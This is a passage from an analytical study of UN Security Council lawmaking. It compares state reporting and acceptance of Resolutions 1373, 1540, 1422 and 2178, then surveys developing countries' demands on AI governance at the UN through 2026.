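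### How many states reported, and how fast

Resolution 1373 gave states ninety days to report, until 27 December 2001. Two weeks after the deadline, the Counter-Terrorism Committee had reports from 117 of the UN's 189 members. The committee's chairman, Jeremy Greenstock, called this an extremely good start, according to *UN Committee Begins Work on Long-Term Effort Against Terrorism* (Aita, 2002). He said the UN usually thought it had done "pretty well" if half its members answered such a complex request on time. By October 2002, 174 states had reported, according to a UN (2002) press release, and the Council publicly called on the remaining seventeen to do so. Six months later, only São Tomé and Príncipe, Swaziland and Vanuatu had sent nothing. By 30 June 2003, the UN had recorded first reports from all 191 members.

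Resolution 1540 gave states until 28 October 2004 to report, twice as long as Resolution 1373 had allowed, but only about fifty met the deadline. That December the committee's chairman reminded the UN Security Council that "intensive consultations" had preceded the resolution, then said that only 86 states had reported. Datan counted 112 reports about a year after adoption and considered this a relatively high number, though states had submitted far more under Resolution 1373 by the same point.

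| Time | Resolution 1373 | Resolution 1540 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortly after the deadline | 117 of 189 (62%), two weeks after | 86 of 191 (45%), five weeks after |
| About a year after adoption | 174 of 191 (91%) | 112 of 191 (59%) |
| About twenty months after adoption | 191 of 191 (100%) | 124 of 191 (65%) |
| Two years after adoption | Already complete | 129 of 191 (68%) |
| March 2026 | Already complete | 185 of 193 (96%) |

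The 1540 Committee's chair told the UN Security Council in November 2023 that 185 states had submitted reports under Resolution 1540. That number has not changed since, and eight states have never reported. Updates have also become rare. The committee has received 539 reports in all, first and later reports combined, but in one recent year only two states sent additional information, although the chair and the experts had been meeting states that had never reported.

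Reporting under Resolution 1373 also weakened after the first round. According to UN News' *Security Council calls on UN Member States to submit counter-terrorism reports* (2003), 51 states were late with their follow-up reports in April 2003. The committee later made more use of country visits, including eight in 2023. The number of reports therefore no longer measures the two systems in the same way, and the first reports are the fairest comparison.

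### Why Resolution 1373 drew faster reports

In both resolutions the Council only "calls upon" states to report, so the wording cannot explain the gap. The attacks of September 2001 explain much of it. Most governments wanted to be seen to cooperate in the months that followed, and Greenstock expected a majority to be "very keen to have a clean nose". A government that ignored his committee also risked unwelcome attention from Washington. By October 2004, the invasion of Iraq had ended much of the sympathy that followed the attacks.

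Many governments also saw terrorism as their own problem. When the Council reviewed the first year of Resolution 1373, Nepal's delegate described a Maoist insurgency, Peru's spoke about the Shining Path and Ethiopia's said his country had been fighting terrorists for a decade. Few states had comparable experience of trafficking in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A justice ministry in a country with no nuclear, chemical or biological industry could reasonably have given its report on Resolution 1540 a low priority.

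The report was also harder to write than the one required by Resolution 1373. That resolution dealt mainly with criminal law, finance, borders and police cooperation, while the laws and controls required by Resolution 1540 often involved several ministries. Tariq Rauf of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute told the news agency IPS, in *Gaps Remain in U.N. WMD Resolution* (2014), that the format was complex and strained the capacity of many states. Britain had tried to help by circulating its own draft report as a model, but it was of limited use to a country without a nuclear regulator or a large chemical industry.

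Greenstock's committee also worked more energetically than the 1540 Committee. He divided its fifteen members into three subcommittees, each expected to review five reports a week, and invited each government to attend the discussion of its own report. The 1540 Committee did not adopt its terms of reference until 13 August 2004, eleven weeks before the reports were due. According to Datan, the United States had resisted any follow-up mechanism until two weeks before the vote, and a year after the resolution was adopted the committee had hired only four experts. The committee did send reminders to all states, and its chairman asked for reports at meetings of the Latin American and Asian groups in 2005.

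When Resolution 1540 was adopted in 2004, governments were also already reporting to the Counter-Terrorism Committee and to the committee on sanctions against al-Qaeda and the Taliban. Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation (1540 Committee)* (2006) found that many of the states that had not reported lacked staff and money and were suffering from "reporting fatigue". A small government office might have replied promptly if the request under Resolution 1540 had come first.

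Datan argues that the treaty behind Resolution 1373 gave that resolution a political legitimacy that Resolution 1540 lacked. On this view, it is misleading to say that states were consulted less on Resolution 1373 than on Resolution 1540, because governments had already negotiated many of Resolution 1373's duties in the General Assembly.

### What the comparison can show

The figures show that an open debate is neither necessary nor sufficient for a fast and nearly universal response to a resolution. Consultation may still have had an effect, because nobody knows how many states would have reported under Resolution 1540 if the sponsors had pushed it through in a fortnight. The number might have been even lower. With only two resolutions to compare, and at least six important differences between them, no calculation could isolate the effect of consultation.

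India, Pakistan and Brazil were among the loudest critics of the Council's method, yet all three had reported by April 2006, when 62 other states had not. If resentment of that method had been the main cause of delay, the loudest critics should have been among the last to report. Most of the critics had foreign ministries able to produce a report, while most of the states that had not reported lacked them. This pattern fits a shortage of capacity much better than a protest. The critics may also have reported because doing so requires little of a government and lets it look cooperative while it goes on objecting.

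Reports are a weak measure of compliance. A state can report on time that it intends to pass a law and never pass it, or enforce adequate export controls for years before reporting them. According to UNODA, only six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations had export control legislation by March 2026, nearly twenty-two years after the Council required every state to have effective export controls. The missing laws matter more than late reports because Southeast Asia has some of the world's busiest ports.

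### The committee after its first two years

On 27 April 2006, the day before the 1540 Committee's original two-year mandate ran out, the Council adopted Resolution 1673, which extended the mandate for two more years. The meeting lasted four minutes, according to a UN (2006) press release. In the resolution, the Council noted that not all states had reported, and it told the committee to intensify its work, so slow compliance had become a reason to keep the committee going.

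Later extensions were longer, except for those of 2021 and February 2022, which were stopgaps because the pandemic had delayed a review that the Council wanted to see first.

| Resolution | Date of adoption | Committee's new end date |
|---|---|---|
| 1673 | 27 April 2006 | 27 April 2008 |
| 1810 | 25 April 2008 | 25 April 2011 |
| 1977 | 20 April 2011 | 25 April 2021 |
| 2572 | 22 April 2021 | 28 February 2022 |
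| 2622 | 25 February 2022 | 30 November 2022 |
| 2663 | 30 November 2022 | 30 November 2032 |

The Council adopted all six unanimously. It did the same with Resolution 2325 on 15 December 2016, halfway through the committee's ten-year term. Spain drafted that resolution, and dozens of states co-sponsored it. It called on states to take account of rapid advances in science and technology and set out the committee's tasks in more detail, but it did not change the end date of the committee's term. None of these texts altered the three basic duties set in 2004.

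The Council adopted Resolution 2663 unanimously in 2022, but only after hard bargaining. Mexico, which chaired the committee, circulated a first draft on 14 November and revised it three times. Russia then objected to an annex describing the role of the committee's experts and to a paragraph on women's participation. On the eve of the vote, it proposed a rival draft that would have renewed the committee without substantive changes. According to Security Council Report, Mexico got its text through by dropping the annex, telling the committee to review its own guidelines on the experts by April 2023, and moving the reference to women into the preamble. Russia then withdrew its draft. After the vote, several members complained that "one Council member" had kept useful proposals out.

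### What non-members gained from the reviews

Between extensions, the Council has had the committee carry out comprehensive reviews of how states are implementing the resolution. These reviews have given governments outside the Council more time to speak than they had in 2004. For the first, the committee held a three-day open meeting in autumn 2009, after the Council had called on all states to take part. It held open consultations again in June 2016 and at the end of May 2022.

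The reviews now give states outside the Council a right to be heard. In 2004, six governments had to write to the Council to get a single day of debate. In Resolution 1977, the Council ordered two reviews during the committee's ten-year term, one after five years and one before any renewal. Resolution 2663 repeated that arrangement and, in an operative paragraph, required the reviews to include open consultations. States outside the Council still have no vote on what the Council then decides.

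They have had less influence on the substance. The best example is the paragraph on women's participation. A group of states from several regions raised the subject at the 2022 consultations, and Mexico put it in an operative paragraph. During the negotiations, "urging" became "encouraging" and the reference ended up in the preamble. In 2004 the governments that wanted disarmament in the operative part of Resolution 1540 also had to settle for a mention in the preamble. In both cases outside pressure got the subject into the text, and a permanent member's resistance helped keep it out of the operative part.

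The committee's members argued over their report on the 2022 review for more than two months. They agreed on it only on 29 November, the day before the Council voted on the renewal that the report was supposed to inform. Russia had sent an official from Moscow, who worked to weaken the text. The members disagreed about new technologies, the financing of proliferation and closer cooperation with the Council's counter-terrorism committees. Their final recommendations were fairly general, so a precise proposal that a government had made in May would have been hard to find in them.

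The committee agreed in December 2025 on how to conduct the 2027 review, Security Council Report notes, and it invited states to update the information it holds on their laws by the end of May 2026. Forty-two states spoke at an open briefing in October 2025, a reasonable turnout for a technical subject, but most UN members did not speak.

### A broken promise or growing acceptance?

A government that supported the draft in 2004 because it expected a temporary committee has some reason to feel misled, since the committee will have existed for more than twenty-eight years if it serves out its present term. Several states wanted a treaty as a permanent replacement, but no such treaty exists. The General Assembly adopted a convention on nuclear terrorism in April 2005, after seven years of negotiation, but it covers only part of the subject, and the resolution's duties continued alongside it.

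The sponsors technically kept to their offer, because the two-year limit did not stop a later Council from voting for an extension. Each extension needed at least nine votes, and the elected members had changed almost completely by the time of each longer renewal. All 15 Council members voted for each of the six extensions, which is hard to explain by pressure alone.

India had raised objections in 2004, but as an elected Council member in 2022 it joined the other fourteen members in voting for the February extension (UN Security Council, 2022). It also voted for the longer renewal in November. India had come to accept the committee but still wanted governments to control it. During the November talks, it sided with China and Russia in wanting the committee, not the Council, to settle the experts' role.

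The votes to extend the committee are nonetheless limited evidence of acceptance. The duties have no end date, so closing the committee would have ended the assistance system but left the obligations in place. Even a government that thought the Council should not legislate therefore had a good reason to vote yes. In his *Explanation of vote* of February 2022, Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said he had supported the extension partly "in the interests of maintaining consensus", and added reservations. Russia also warned against letting the committee become "an invigilator, controller or judge".

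The renewals suggest that states increasingly accept a weak committee. They have tolerated it for over twenty years partly because it has so little power over them, and its members have blocked most attempts to give its experts more freedom. States have not accepted that the Council has a general right to make law. Ten years after the resolution, Rauf still reported concern among several states that powerful governments were using the Council to bypass negotiating bodies in which more countries have a seat. To convince governments that a future measure is temporary, its sponsor would have to put an end date on the duties as well as on the committee.

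### What surveys show about procedure and results

A survey experiment can separate the effect of a fair hearing from the effect of a useful rule, which the history of two resolutions cannot do. Researchers describe the same institution differently to randomly chosen groups of people and compare their answers. *Institutional Sources of Legitimacy for International Organisations* (2019), by Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg, reports such an experiment. It surveyed the public in four countries in different regions about bodies that deal with the economy, security and climate.

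The researchers divided both procedure and performance into democratic, technocratic and fair qualities. A procedure can be democratic because it lets affected people take part, or technocratic because it relies on experts. Performance can mean solving the problem or sharing the benefits fairly. Both procedure and performance affected how legitimate people thought a body was, and no single quality explained the results. Fewer of the qualities mattered for security bodies than for economic ones, so a technique that wins goodwill for a trade or lending body may do less for the Security Council.

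Other experiments found a larger role for outcomes. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019), by Peter Esaiasson and colleagues, reported a large set of experiments on decisions by domestic authorities, some with written scenarios and some in real settings. People responded to fair treatment, but whether they liked the decision was by far the strongest influence on whether they accepted it. Farsan Ghassim, Mathias Koenig-Archibugi and Luis Cabrera found something similar about the UN in 2022. They asked people in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States to choose between pairs of hypothetical designs for the organisation that differed on nine features. Respondents tended to favour more direct representation of citizens, but their preferences also depended on whether their own country would gain or lose influence.

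The two sets of findings are compatible. Dellmuth and her colleagues asked whether people thought an institution was legitimate, while Esaiasson's team asked whether people would accept a particular decision. People can admire an institution's procedures and still resist a decision that leaves them worse off. Acceptance of a particular decision is more relevant to Resolution 1540, since the resolution burdened states that had little to gain from it.

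Surveys of officials and other influential people are more relevant to the governments that have to carry out such a resolution. Verhaegen, Scholte and Tallberg (2021) surveyed 599 leading figures from several countries and sectors about the Security Council, the International Monetary Fund and the UN climate convention. Those who were more satisfied with an institution's procedures and performance also thought it more legitimate. Because the study did not include an experiment, the causation could run the other way, and people who already trusted the Council may have judged its procedures more favourably. A related study of Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia and the United States found that leading figures generally had more confidence in international organisations than the public did. Surveys of the public may therefore be a poor guide to what officials think.

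Surveys about fairness are an even poorer guide to what governments do. A respondent gives an opinion in a few seconds and faces no consequences for it. A foreign ministry that was pleased with how it was heard in New York still has to persuade the customs service, the justice ministry and parliament to act, and few people there will know or care that its ambassador spoke in an open debate. Governments also bargain, which survey respondents cannot do. Pakistan voted for Resolution 1540 after winning changes to the text, when it had other reasons to please Washington, and nobody could have predicted that vote from a questionnaire about fairness.

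The experiments make it plausible that a fair procedure improves a government's attitude to a rule, and that some of this goodwill remains even when the rule is unwelcome. They don't show how many more states would report, legislate or enforce as a result. The reporting record suggests that many small states would not do so until someone also paid for legal help.

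## Resolutions 1422 and 2178: a hearing without agreement, and signatures without a long negotiation

The sponsors of Resolution 1540 heard other governments in public, changed the text and recruited co-sponsors, so its history cannot show which of these steps won acceptance. Two other Chapter VII resolutions make the effects of these steps easier to separate. The Council held a long public debate before adopting Resolution 1422 in July 2002, but the measure lost support and lapsed after two years. In September 2014, 104 states co-sponsored the draft of Resolution 2178, even though the Council heard no state from outside its membership in public before adopting it.

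### A shield for peacekeepers

The International Criminal Court tries people for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes when national courts will not or cannot. Its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, took effect on 1 July 2002. The United States had not joined, but the Court could still try an American for a crime committed in a country that had. Under Article 16 of the treaty, the Court must suspend an investigation or prosecution for twelve months if the Security Council requests it in a Chapter VII resolution, and the Council may repeat the request "under the same conditions".

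The United States used its veto to get protection for its peacekeepers. On 30 June 2002 it blocked the renewal of the UN mission in Bosnia and Herzegovina, which the Council then extended twice, first by three days and then by twelve. The successive drafts appear in the Coalition for the International Criminal Court's *Compilation of Documents on UN Security Council Resolutions 1422 / 1487* (2004). The Coalition campaigned for the Court and obtained some of the drafts unofficially.

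| Date in 2002 | Proposed by | What the text would have done |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | United States | Given all peacekeepers immunity everywhere except in their own country, unless that country or the Council waived it |
| 27 June | United States | Given immunity to personnel in Bosnia from states outside the Court |
| 27 June | France | Had the Council consider suspensions case by case |
| 3 July | United States | Suspended cases for a year, with automatic renewal unless the Council decided otherwise |
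| 10 July | United States | Suspended cases for a year, with a stated intention to renew |
| 10 July | France | Required the Court to notify the Council before proceeding |

The draft of 3 July would have reversed the effect of the veto. Under Article 16, the Council must vote for each suspension, so any permanent member can veto one. With automatic renewal, the Council would have had to vote to end the suspension, which the United States could have vetoed. Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, wrote to Colin Powell the same day that the method "flies in the face of treaty law".

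### The debate of 10 July 2002

Canada, in a letter of 3 July, and New Zealand both asked for a public meeting, which took place two days before the vote. The United Nations' *Bosnia Mission Mandate in Question, as Security Council Debates Legal Exposure* (2002) lists 39 speakers, 24 of them from outside the Council. The meeting times it gives add up to just over four and a half hours, nearly as long as the debate on Resolution 1540.

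Most speakers defended the Court. At the UN Security Council's *4568th meeting* (2002), Canada's delegate said that the Council "has not been empowered to rewrite treaties" and that if it could change the Court's treaty, it could change the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty next. He also argued that the Council could not use Chapter VII because nothing was threatening the peace, and warned that Canada might have to examine whether a Council resolution was legal.

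New Zealand's delegate had helped negotiate Article 16. He described it as a hard-won compromise between Council members and other states, meant for particular situations in which a prosecution might get in the way of ending a war. He argued that a general exemption, granted before anyone had accused a peacekeeper, would amend the treaty without its parties' consent.

The American delegate replied that his government had turned to Article 16 because other Council members had urged it to. He argued that peacekeepers should not face extra legal risks under a treaty their governments had never joined. In 2004, India and Pakistan made a similar argument about the weapons treaties. The Court's supporters had a good answer, which was that a state may try foreigners for crimes on its own territory and may share that power with an international court.

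Resolution 1422 damaged goodwill even though it was unlikely ever to affect a real case. Annan said that no UN peacekeeper had ever come near committing such crimes, and according to a chart that the Coalition distributed, no American peacekeeper was exposed to the Court at all.

### What the sponsors changed

On the day of the debate, the United States replaced automatic renewal with a statement that the Council intended to renew. Council members had been resisting automatic renewal for a week, so the public criticism probably reinforced a concession that private opposition had already made likely.

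On 12 July Mauritius put forward wording that Britain had reportedly drafted. It applied the suspension only "if a case arises" and committed the Council to considering renewals case by case. The Council kept the phrase "if a case arises" but dropped the commitment on renewals. The final text still covered every future case against personnel from states outside the Court. In a paragraph beginning with "decides", the Council also told all states to take no action inconsistent with the suspension.

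The Council adopted the resolution unanimously that evening, at a meeting that lasted three minutes according to the United Nations' *Press Release SC/7450* (2002). The president circulated a protest letter from Brazil, Canada, New Zealand and South Africa. These countries interpreted the paragraph addressed to states as an order not to hand suspects over to the Court. The Coalition says that the United States and Britain applied extreme pressure and that Mexico and Ireland were the last to give in. The Coalition was not a neutral observer, but France later said that the danger to UN missions had been one reason for its vote.

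The legal case against the resolution was also less clear than it appeared in the debate. Amnesty International, which opposed the measure, relayed accounts that, in a closed briefing, the UN's legal counsel had found the draft consistent with Article 16 "in the present circumstances".

### The abstentions and the lapse

The United States introduced the renewal on 9 June 2003 with the operative wording unchanged apart from the dates. Canada, Jordan, Liechtenstein, New Zealand and Switzerland had already asked for another open debate. At the UN Security Council's *4772nd meeting* (2003), on 12 June, members heard the outside speakers and voted in the same sitting, so the speeches had no chance of changing the text. The renewal passed as Resolution 1487 with twelve votes in favour and none against. France, Germany and Syria abstained.

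Annan told the meeting he hoped renewal would not become "an annual routine". Germany's delegate said the Council should not amend a treaty that ninety states had ratified. Some governments that voted yes were also uneasy. Pakistan's delegate said the Council could not unilaterally amend treaties, and Cameroon's said it was not for the Council to rewrite the Rome Statute. Britain defended the resolution as an exceptional measure, consistent with Article 16.

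France based its abstention on the phrase "for as long as may be necessary". Its delegate argued that these words required the Council to judge each year whether the exemption was still needed. He could not have made that argument if renewal had been automatic.

In May 2004 the United States asked for a vote on the next renewal at 48 hours' notice, five weeks before the exemption ran out. Human Rights Watch's *U.S. Tries to Get Off the Hook on War Crimes* (2004), which reports the request, calls it a deliberate effort to curtail debate. Photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq had recently appeared. The vote did not take place. According to a campaigners' notice on Scoop, a New Zealand news site, the United States then offered a text acknowledging that this renewal would be the last.

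This was not enough. Leopold and Arieff (2004), in *US Drops UN Measure to Shield Its Soldiers Abroad*, reported that more than seven members had signalled they would abstain, which left the draft short of nine votes. The United States withdrew it on 23 June, and the exemption expired a week later. Washington then pulled out some of its peacekeepers. It had also signed agreements with about ninety countries not to surrender Americans to the Court. ASIL's *U.S. Drops Plan to Exempt G.I.'s from U.N. Court* explains that the Rome Statute requires the Court to respect such agreements.

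### Why the hearing did not win acceptance

The sponsors never met governments' main objection, which was that the Council should not grant a general exemption in advance. All three drafts that reached the Council in final form granted one, and the concessions affected how long it would last and how it would be renewed. Opponents had already made their case in public and could repeat it at each renewal, so the hearing probably helped them more than it helped the sponsors.

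Several members had also voted yes under duress, because the American veto threatened the mission in Bosnia and, potentially, every other UN peacekeeping operation. In 2003 France said this danger had passed and stopped supporting the exemption. Threats can produce a unanimous vote, but they give governments no reason to keep supporting a measure once the danger has passed.

The prison scandal makes it harder to say how much these earlier objections mattered. China had voted for the exemption twice and did not belong to the Court. Its ambassador told RFE/RL (2004) that, because of the abuse, his government was under pressure not to give the United States "a blank check". But France and Germany had abstained a year before the scandal, and Brazil, which had signed the protest letter in 2002, had since joined the Council. Several members also told Voice of America (*US Withdraws UN Resolution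 Seeking Criminal Court Exemption*, 2004) that Annan's criticism had persuaded them. The scandal may explain the timing, but support for the exemption was already shrinking.

Dropping automatic renewal turned out to be the most valuable concession. Under the adopted text, seven abstentions in 2004 were enough to end the exemption without a veto, whereas they would have changed nothing under the draft of 3 July 2002.

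### Resolution 2178 and the summit of September 2014

By September 2014 more than 13,000 people from over eighty countries had joined Islamic State or the al-Nusra Front, according to a UN estimate. The United States, which held the Council presidency, announced a summit on these foreign fighters in a letter dated 3 September.

Resolution 2178 requires every state to prevent and suppress the recruitment, transport and equipping of foreign terrorist fighters and the financing of their travel. States' criminal laws must allow them to prosecute people who travel, or try to travel, abroad for terrorism. States must also refuse entry or transit to anyone if they have credible information that the person is travelling for that purpose. The resolution builds on Resolution 1373 and, like it, does not define terrorism.

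Security Council Report's *Security Council Summit Meeting and Resolution on Foreign Terrorist Fighters* (2014) describes two American-led rounds of talks among Council members, followed by bilateral talks. The Moscow Times' *Russia Backs UN Draft Resolution Against Islamic State Terrorism* (2014) reports that by 19 September a Russian official was calling the draft acceptable on the whole. The text was final on 22 September, and the Council adopted it two days later, 21 days after the American letter.

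Security Council Report found that the talks went smoothly and that no member had significant concerns. Russia had the text call on states to stop terrorists from abusing refugee status. Chad and China wanted it to spell out the principles of the UN Charter to stress respect for sovereignty, and Jordan wanted it to address the danger to neighbouring countries. Members also discussed human rights law and Europe's border-free Schengen area. They left one serious gap by not making clear how a wrongly stopped traveller could challenge the information against him.

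The Americans had planned a briefing for Council members only, but so many other governments were interested that it became an open debate. At the UN Security Council's *7272nd meeting* (2014), President Obama put the draft to the vote before anyone had made a speech, and all fifteen members voted in favour. More than fifty people spoke at the meeting, many of them presidents and prime ministers. Because the vote came first, states outside the Council could endorse the new law or complain about it but not change it.

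### What the 104 signatures show

Before the vote, the president read out the names of all the sponsors, which were 12 Council members and 92 other states. Argentina, China and Russia voted for the resolution but did not sponsor it. A count by UN regional group, with the United States included among the Western states, shows that sponsorship was uneven across regions.

| Regional group | Sponsors | UN members | Share |
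|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 29 | 100% |
| Eastern Europe | 21 | 23 | 91% |
| Asia-Pacific | 26 | 54 | 48% |
| Africa | 22 | 54 | 41% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 6 | 33 | 18% |
| All | 104 | 193 | 54% |

An American government editorial on Voice of America called the 104 signatures an indication of "global consensus". The signatories were a majority of UN members, but they included only 54 of the 141 states in Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean. Japan and South Korea were among those 54.

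Signing placed little burden on a government. The resolution bound all states equally from the moment of the vote, and sponsors promised no money and took on no extra duties. Governments also had good reasons to show solidarity that week. Islamic State had murdered two American journalists and a British aid worker, and a French hostage was killed in Algeria just before the summit. A government that wanted American help, or a friendly meeting with Obama's delegation, lost nothing by signing.

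Even so, the list suggests some agreement. Algeria, Egypt, Indonesia, Malaysia and Nepal had all objected in 2004 to putting Resolution 1540 under Chapter VII. Ten years later all five sponsored a Chapter VII text that ordered states to have particular criminal laws. They were probably willing to let the Council legislate on terrorism because it threatened them more directly than nuclear smuggling did, not because they had changed their minds about the Council's powers. India, Pakistan, Brazil, South Africa, Iran and Cuba, which had also criticised the draft of Resolution 1540, did not sign.

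In the United Nations' *CTED Executive Director welcomes Security Council resolution on foreign terrorist fighters* (2014), Jean-Paul Laborde, the head of the Council's counter-terrorism directorate, called the co-sponsorship a testimony to states' resolve. He spoke on the day of the vote, before any state could have acted on the resolution. Testing his claim would require the date on which each country passed its law, and even then simply comparing sponsors with other states would mislead. Forty-six of the 104 sponsors belonged to the Council of Europe, which in 2015 adopted a protocol requiring members that joined it to criminalise travel for terrorism. If those countries legislated sooner, the protocol or their larger justice ministries could explain it just as well as co-sponsorship.

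### The three resolutions compared

| Point | Resolution 1422 (2002) | Resolution 1540 (2004) | Resolution 2178 (2014) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for comment | 23 days from first draft to vote; outside states spoke two days before it | About five weeks for elected members; outside states spoke six days before the vote | 21 days from the American letter to the vote; outside states spoke after it |
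| Changes made | Lasting immunity became a one-year suspension; the general exemption stayed | Interdiction removed, treaties protected, disarmament mentioned, committee given an end date | Wording on refugee status; no reported change to the main duties |
| Link to an existing treaty | Used the Rome Statute in a way many of its parties opposed | Protected three weapons treaties and filled a gap they had left | Built on Resolution 1373, which drew on a treaty against terrorist financing |
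| Who bore the burden | States in the Court, mostly as a matter of principle | All states, especially those with few officials | All states, and travellers whom they stop |
| Acceptance afterwards | Unanimous vote, then three abstentions, then withdrawal | Six unanimous extensions of the committee; 185 states reported | Unanimous vote and 104 sponsors; further duties adopted unanimously in 2017 |

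Resolution 1422 fared worse than Resolution 2178, and the treaty link and the burden explain this better than time for comment or redrafting. Many governments saw Resolution 1422 as damaging a treaty they had just negotiated, for the benefit of one powerful state. Resolution 2178 dealt with a danger that many of them shared and extended duties they already had. Time for comment does not explain the difference, since the two resolutions took almost equally long and Resolution 1422 had the earlier public hearing. The amount of redrafting does not explain it either, since the sponsors of Resolution 1422 gave up more of their first draft than those of Resolution 2178 did.

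Three cases cannot prove this, and Resolution 1422 also looks worse because its exemption needed a new vote every year, so members could end it by abstaining. The duties in Resolutions 1540 and 2178 did not need renewal. Brazil and Algeria were both on the Council in 2005. If the duties in Resolution 1540 had come up for renewal that year, their votes would have been better evidence of acceptance than any later vote to extend the committee.

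## What developing countries have asked for on artificial intelligence at the UN

The Security Council's five main meetings on artificial intelligence, held between July 2023 and November 2026, led to no resolution. Over the same period the General Assembly adopted several non-binding texts. It is fairly clear from the speeches and votes that developing countries would want a part in writing any binding rule, access to the technology, money and training, and some check on the few countries and companies that build the most advanced systems. They agree much less about which UN body should write the rule.

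### Five meetings without a decision

Britain convened the Security Council's first meeting on artificial intelligence and the United States convened the second. The only governments that spoke at either were Council members. In July 2023 Brazil, then an elected member, argued that the General Assembly was the best place for a long discussion of artificial intelligence because every state belongs to it. This was consistent with Brazil's complaint in 2006 that the Council was legislating for everyone.

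| Date | Convened by | Who spoke for governments | Decision on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | United Kingdom | Council members | None |
| 19 December 2024 | United States | Council members | None |
| 24 September 2025 | South Korea | Members and outside states | None |
| 23 September 2026 | Council session with company heads | Members, in press reports | None reported |
| 24 November 2026 | Latvia | Members and outside states | None reported |

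Many of the sharpest speeches came from states with a vote on the Security Council. Algeria, Guyana, Pakistan, Panama, Sierra Leone and Somalia were all elected members in September 2025. In 2026 seven of the ten elected members belonged to the Group of 77, a bloc of 134 developing countries that negotiates together on economic questions. Those seven could have stopped a resolution by all abstaining, as members threatened to do in 2004 over the exemption for American peacekeepers.

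Security Council members have found it hard to agree even on non-binding language. In September 2026 they planned to adopt a presidential statement on terrorism, their first in five years. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported tense talks beforehand, partly over wording on new technology. Such a statement needs the agreement of all fifteen members and creates no duties, so a binding text on the same technology would probably be even harder to agree on.

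### A part in writing the rules

The clearest objection to rules made elsewhere came at the September 2026 session, where the heads of two leading American AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, also spoke. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, said that developing countries should not be "mere recipients of standards and norms" that they had little part in shaping. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026) also quotes her warning that the technology could reproduce the economic imbalances of earlier decades. Her country had joined the Council that January, but this had not settled her complaint about who designs the standards before anyone votes on them.

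Bangladesh's foreign minister, who chaired the General Assembly's 2026 debate, said that 128 delegations had raised artificial intelligence, up from five delegations four years earlier. Belize's prime minister, John Briceño, told the Assembly that badly governed AI could leave developing countries dependent on "technologies and rules designed elsewhere". A government could end one of these two kinds of dependence without ending the other, since a small state might help to write a rule and still have to rent every system the rule covers.

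India made the same point to the Council on 24 November 2026, speaking as a non-member. Its ambassador, Parvathaneni Harish, objected to treating Global South countries as mere consumers with no say in how others develop, regulate and deploy the technology. According to ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026), he also called it vital to expand the Council's permanent and elected membership. India has long wanted a permanent seat, so a fair hearing at an open debate falls well short of the participation it is asking for.

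### Access to the technology

At the September 2025 meeting, Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, said that internet coverage in Africa stood at 38 per cent, compared with a world average above 68 per cent, and that the continent had 18 per cent of the world's people but only 1 per cent of its capacity to store and process data. He added that Africa refused to become a "lab rat" for testing new systems. The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General* also reports that Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism". The African Union's July 2024 strategy on artificial intelligence aims to build capacity and attract investment as well as reduce risk.

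India says poverty is only part of the problem. In November 2026 Harish told the Council that it must address "technology denial" and the use of export controls and licensing for strategic advantage. The Group of 77's leaders had similarly rejected technological monopolies that hold back developing countries at their Havana summit in September 2023. Digital Watch's *UNSC meeting* records that Ecuador asked for more technology transfer at an October 2024 Council meeting on science, and that China supported it.

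This demand has changed little since Algeria and China made it over Resolution 1540, but more countries now have a stake in it. Almost every government expects to use artificial intelligence in its schools, clinics and tax offices, while few of the countries that worried about nuclear controls in 2004 planned to build reactors.

### Protection from misuse, and from power

India wants controls as well as access. In the same speech, Harish called the potential misuse of these technologies by terrorists and other non-state actors "a matter of grave concern" and said governments must address the risks without hesitation. Yemen's vice-president had raised the same concern in September 2025, citing the Houthis' use of technology against ships in the Red Sea.

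India's two requests are hard to satisfy together. If the Council ordered every state to license exports of advanced AI systems, much as it did for weapons-related materials in 2004, it would be acting on India's worry about terrorists through the same kind of controls that India says rich countries abuse. To satisfy India, the text would have to address terrorism and also explain on what grounds a supplier may refuse a buyer. No provision of Resolution 1540 explains this.

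Pakistan, an elected member, was more worried about armies using AI. Its defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, told the Council in September 2025 that in the recent conflict with India a nuclear-armed state had for the first time used autonomous munitions and fast dual-capable cruise missiles against another. He argued that AI lowers the threshold for using force and leaves diplomats less time. Pakistan had an obvious interest in describing a danger from its neighbour, but a resolution confined to non-state actors would leave out most of what Asif complained about.

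Other governments were more concerned about the owners of the technology. Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Timothy Kabba, reminded the Council that earlier inventions, from the technology of the slave trade to gunpowder, had reached Africa as instruments of harm. He asked for a global framework to limit the consequences of "a few countries and private companies wielding such immense power". Panama's minister also wanted an international framework, to ensure transparency, equal access and effective regulation. Both ministers were asking for more regulation, whereas India was objecting to too much of one kind, licensing. A government can hold both views, but a negotiator would have to ask each one which kind of regulation it meant.

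Small states do not share a single position on this either. Fiji's prime minister stressed that peace is "ultimately a human process", and Briceño said that well-governed AI could widen access to knowledge and improve public services. Singapore's foreign minister called his country "a tiny city state" outside the Council, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. But Singapore is rich and runs large data centres, so it has less reason than Belize to fear being cut off. VietnamPlus' *Le Vietnam appelle à mettre les technologies au service de la paix* (2026) reports that Viet Nam, speaking from outside the Council in November 2026, asked for effective human control, risk assessment and accountability wherever AI systems affect decisions on the use of force.

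About a hundred countries pressed for talks on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons at a meeting in Geneva in November 2026 but did not get them, Global Issues reported. India accepts that humans must keep control of such weapons but wants discussions to stay within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. One country can therefore hold up the talks, which is one reason some governments might look to another body.

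### The General Assembly's texts

The General Assembly's resolutions on civilian AI bind nobody, but they show which packages governments will put their names to.

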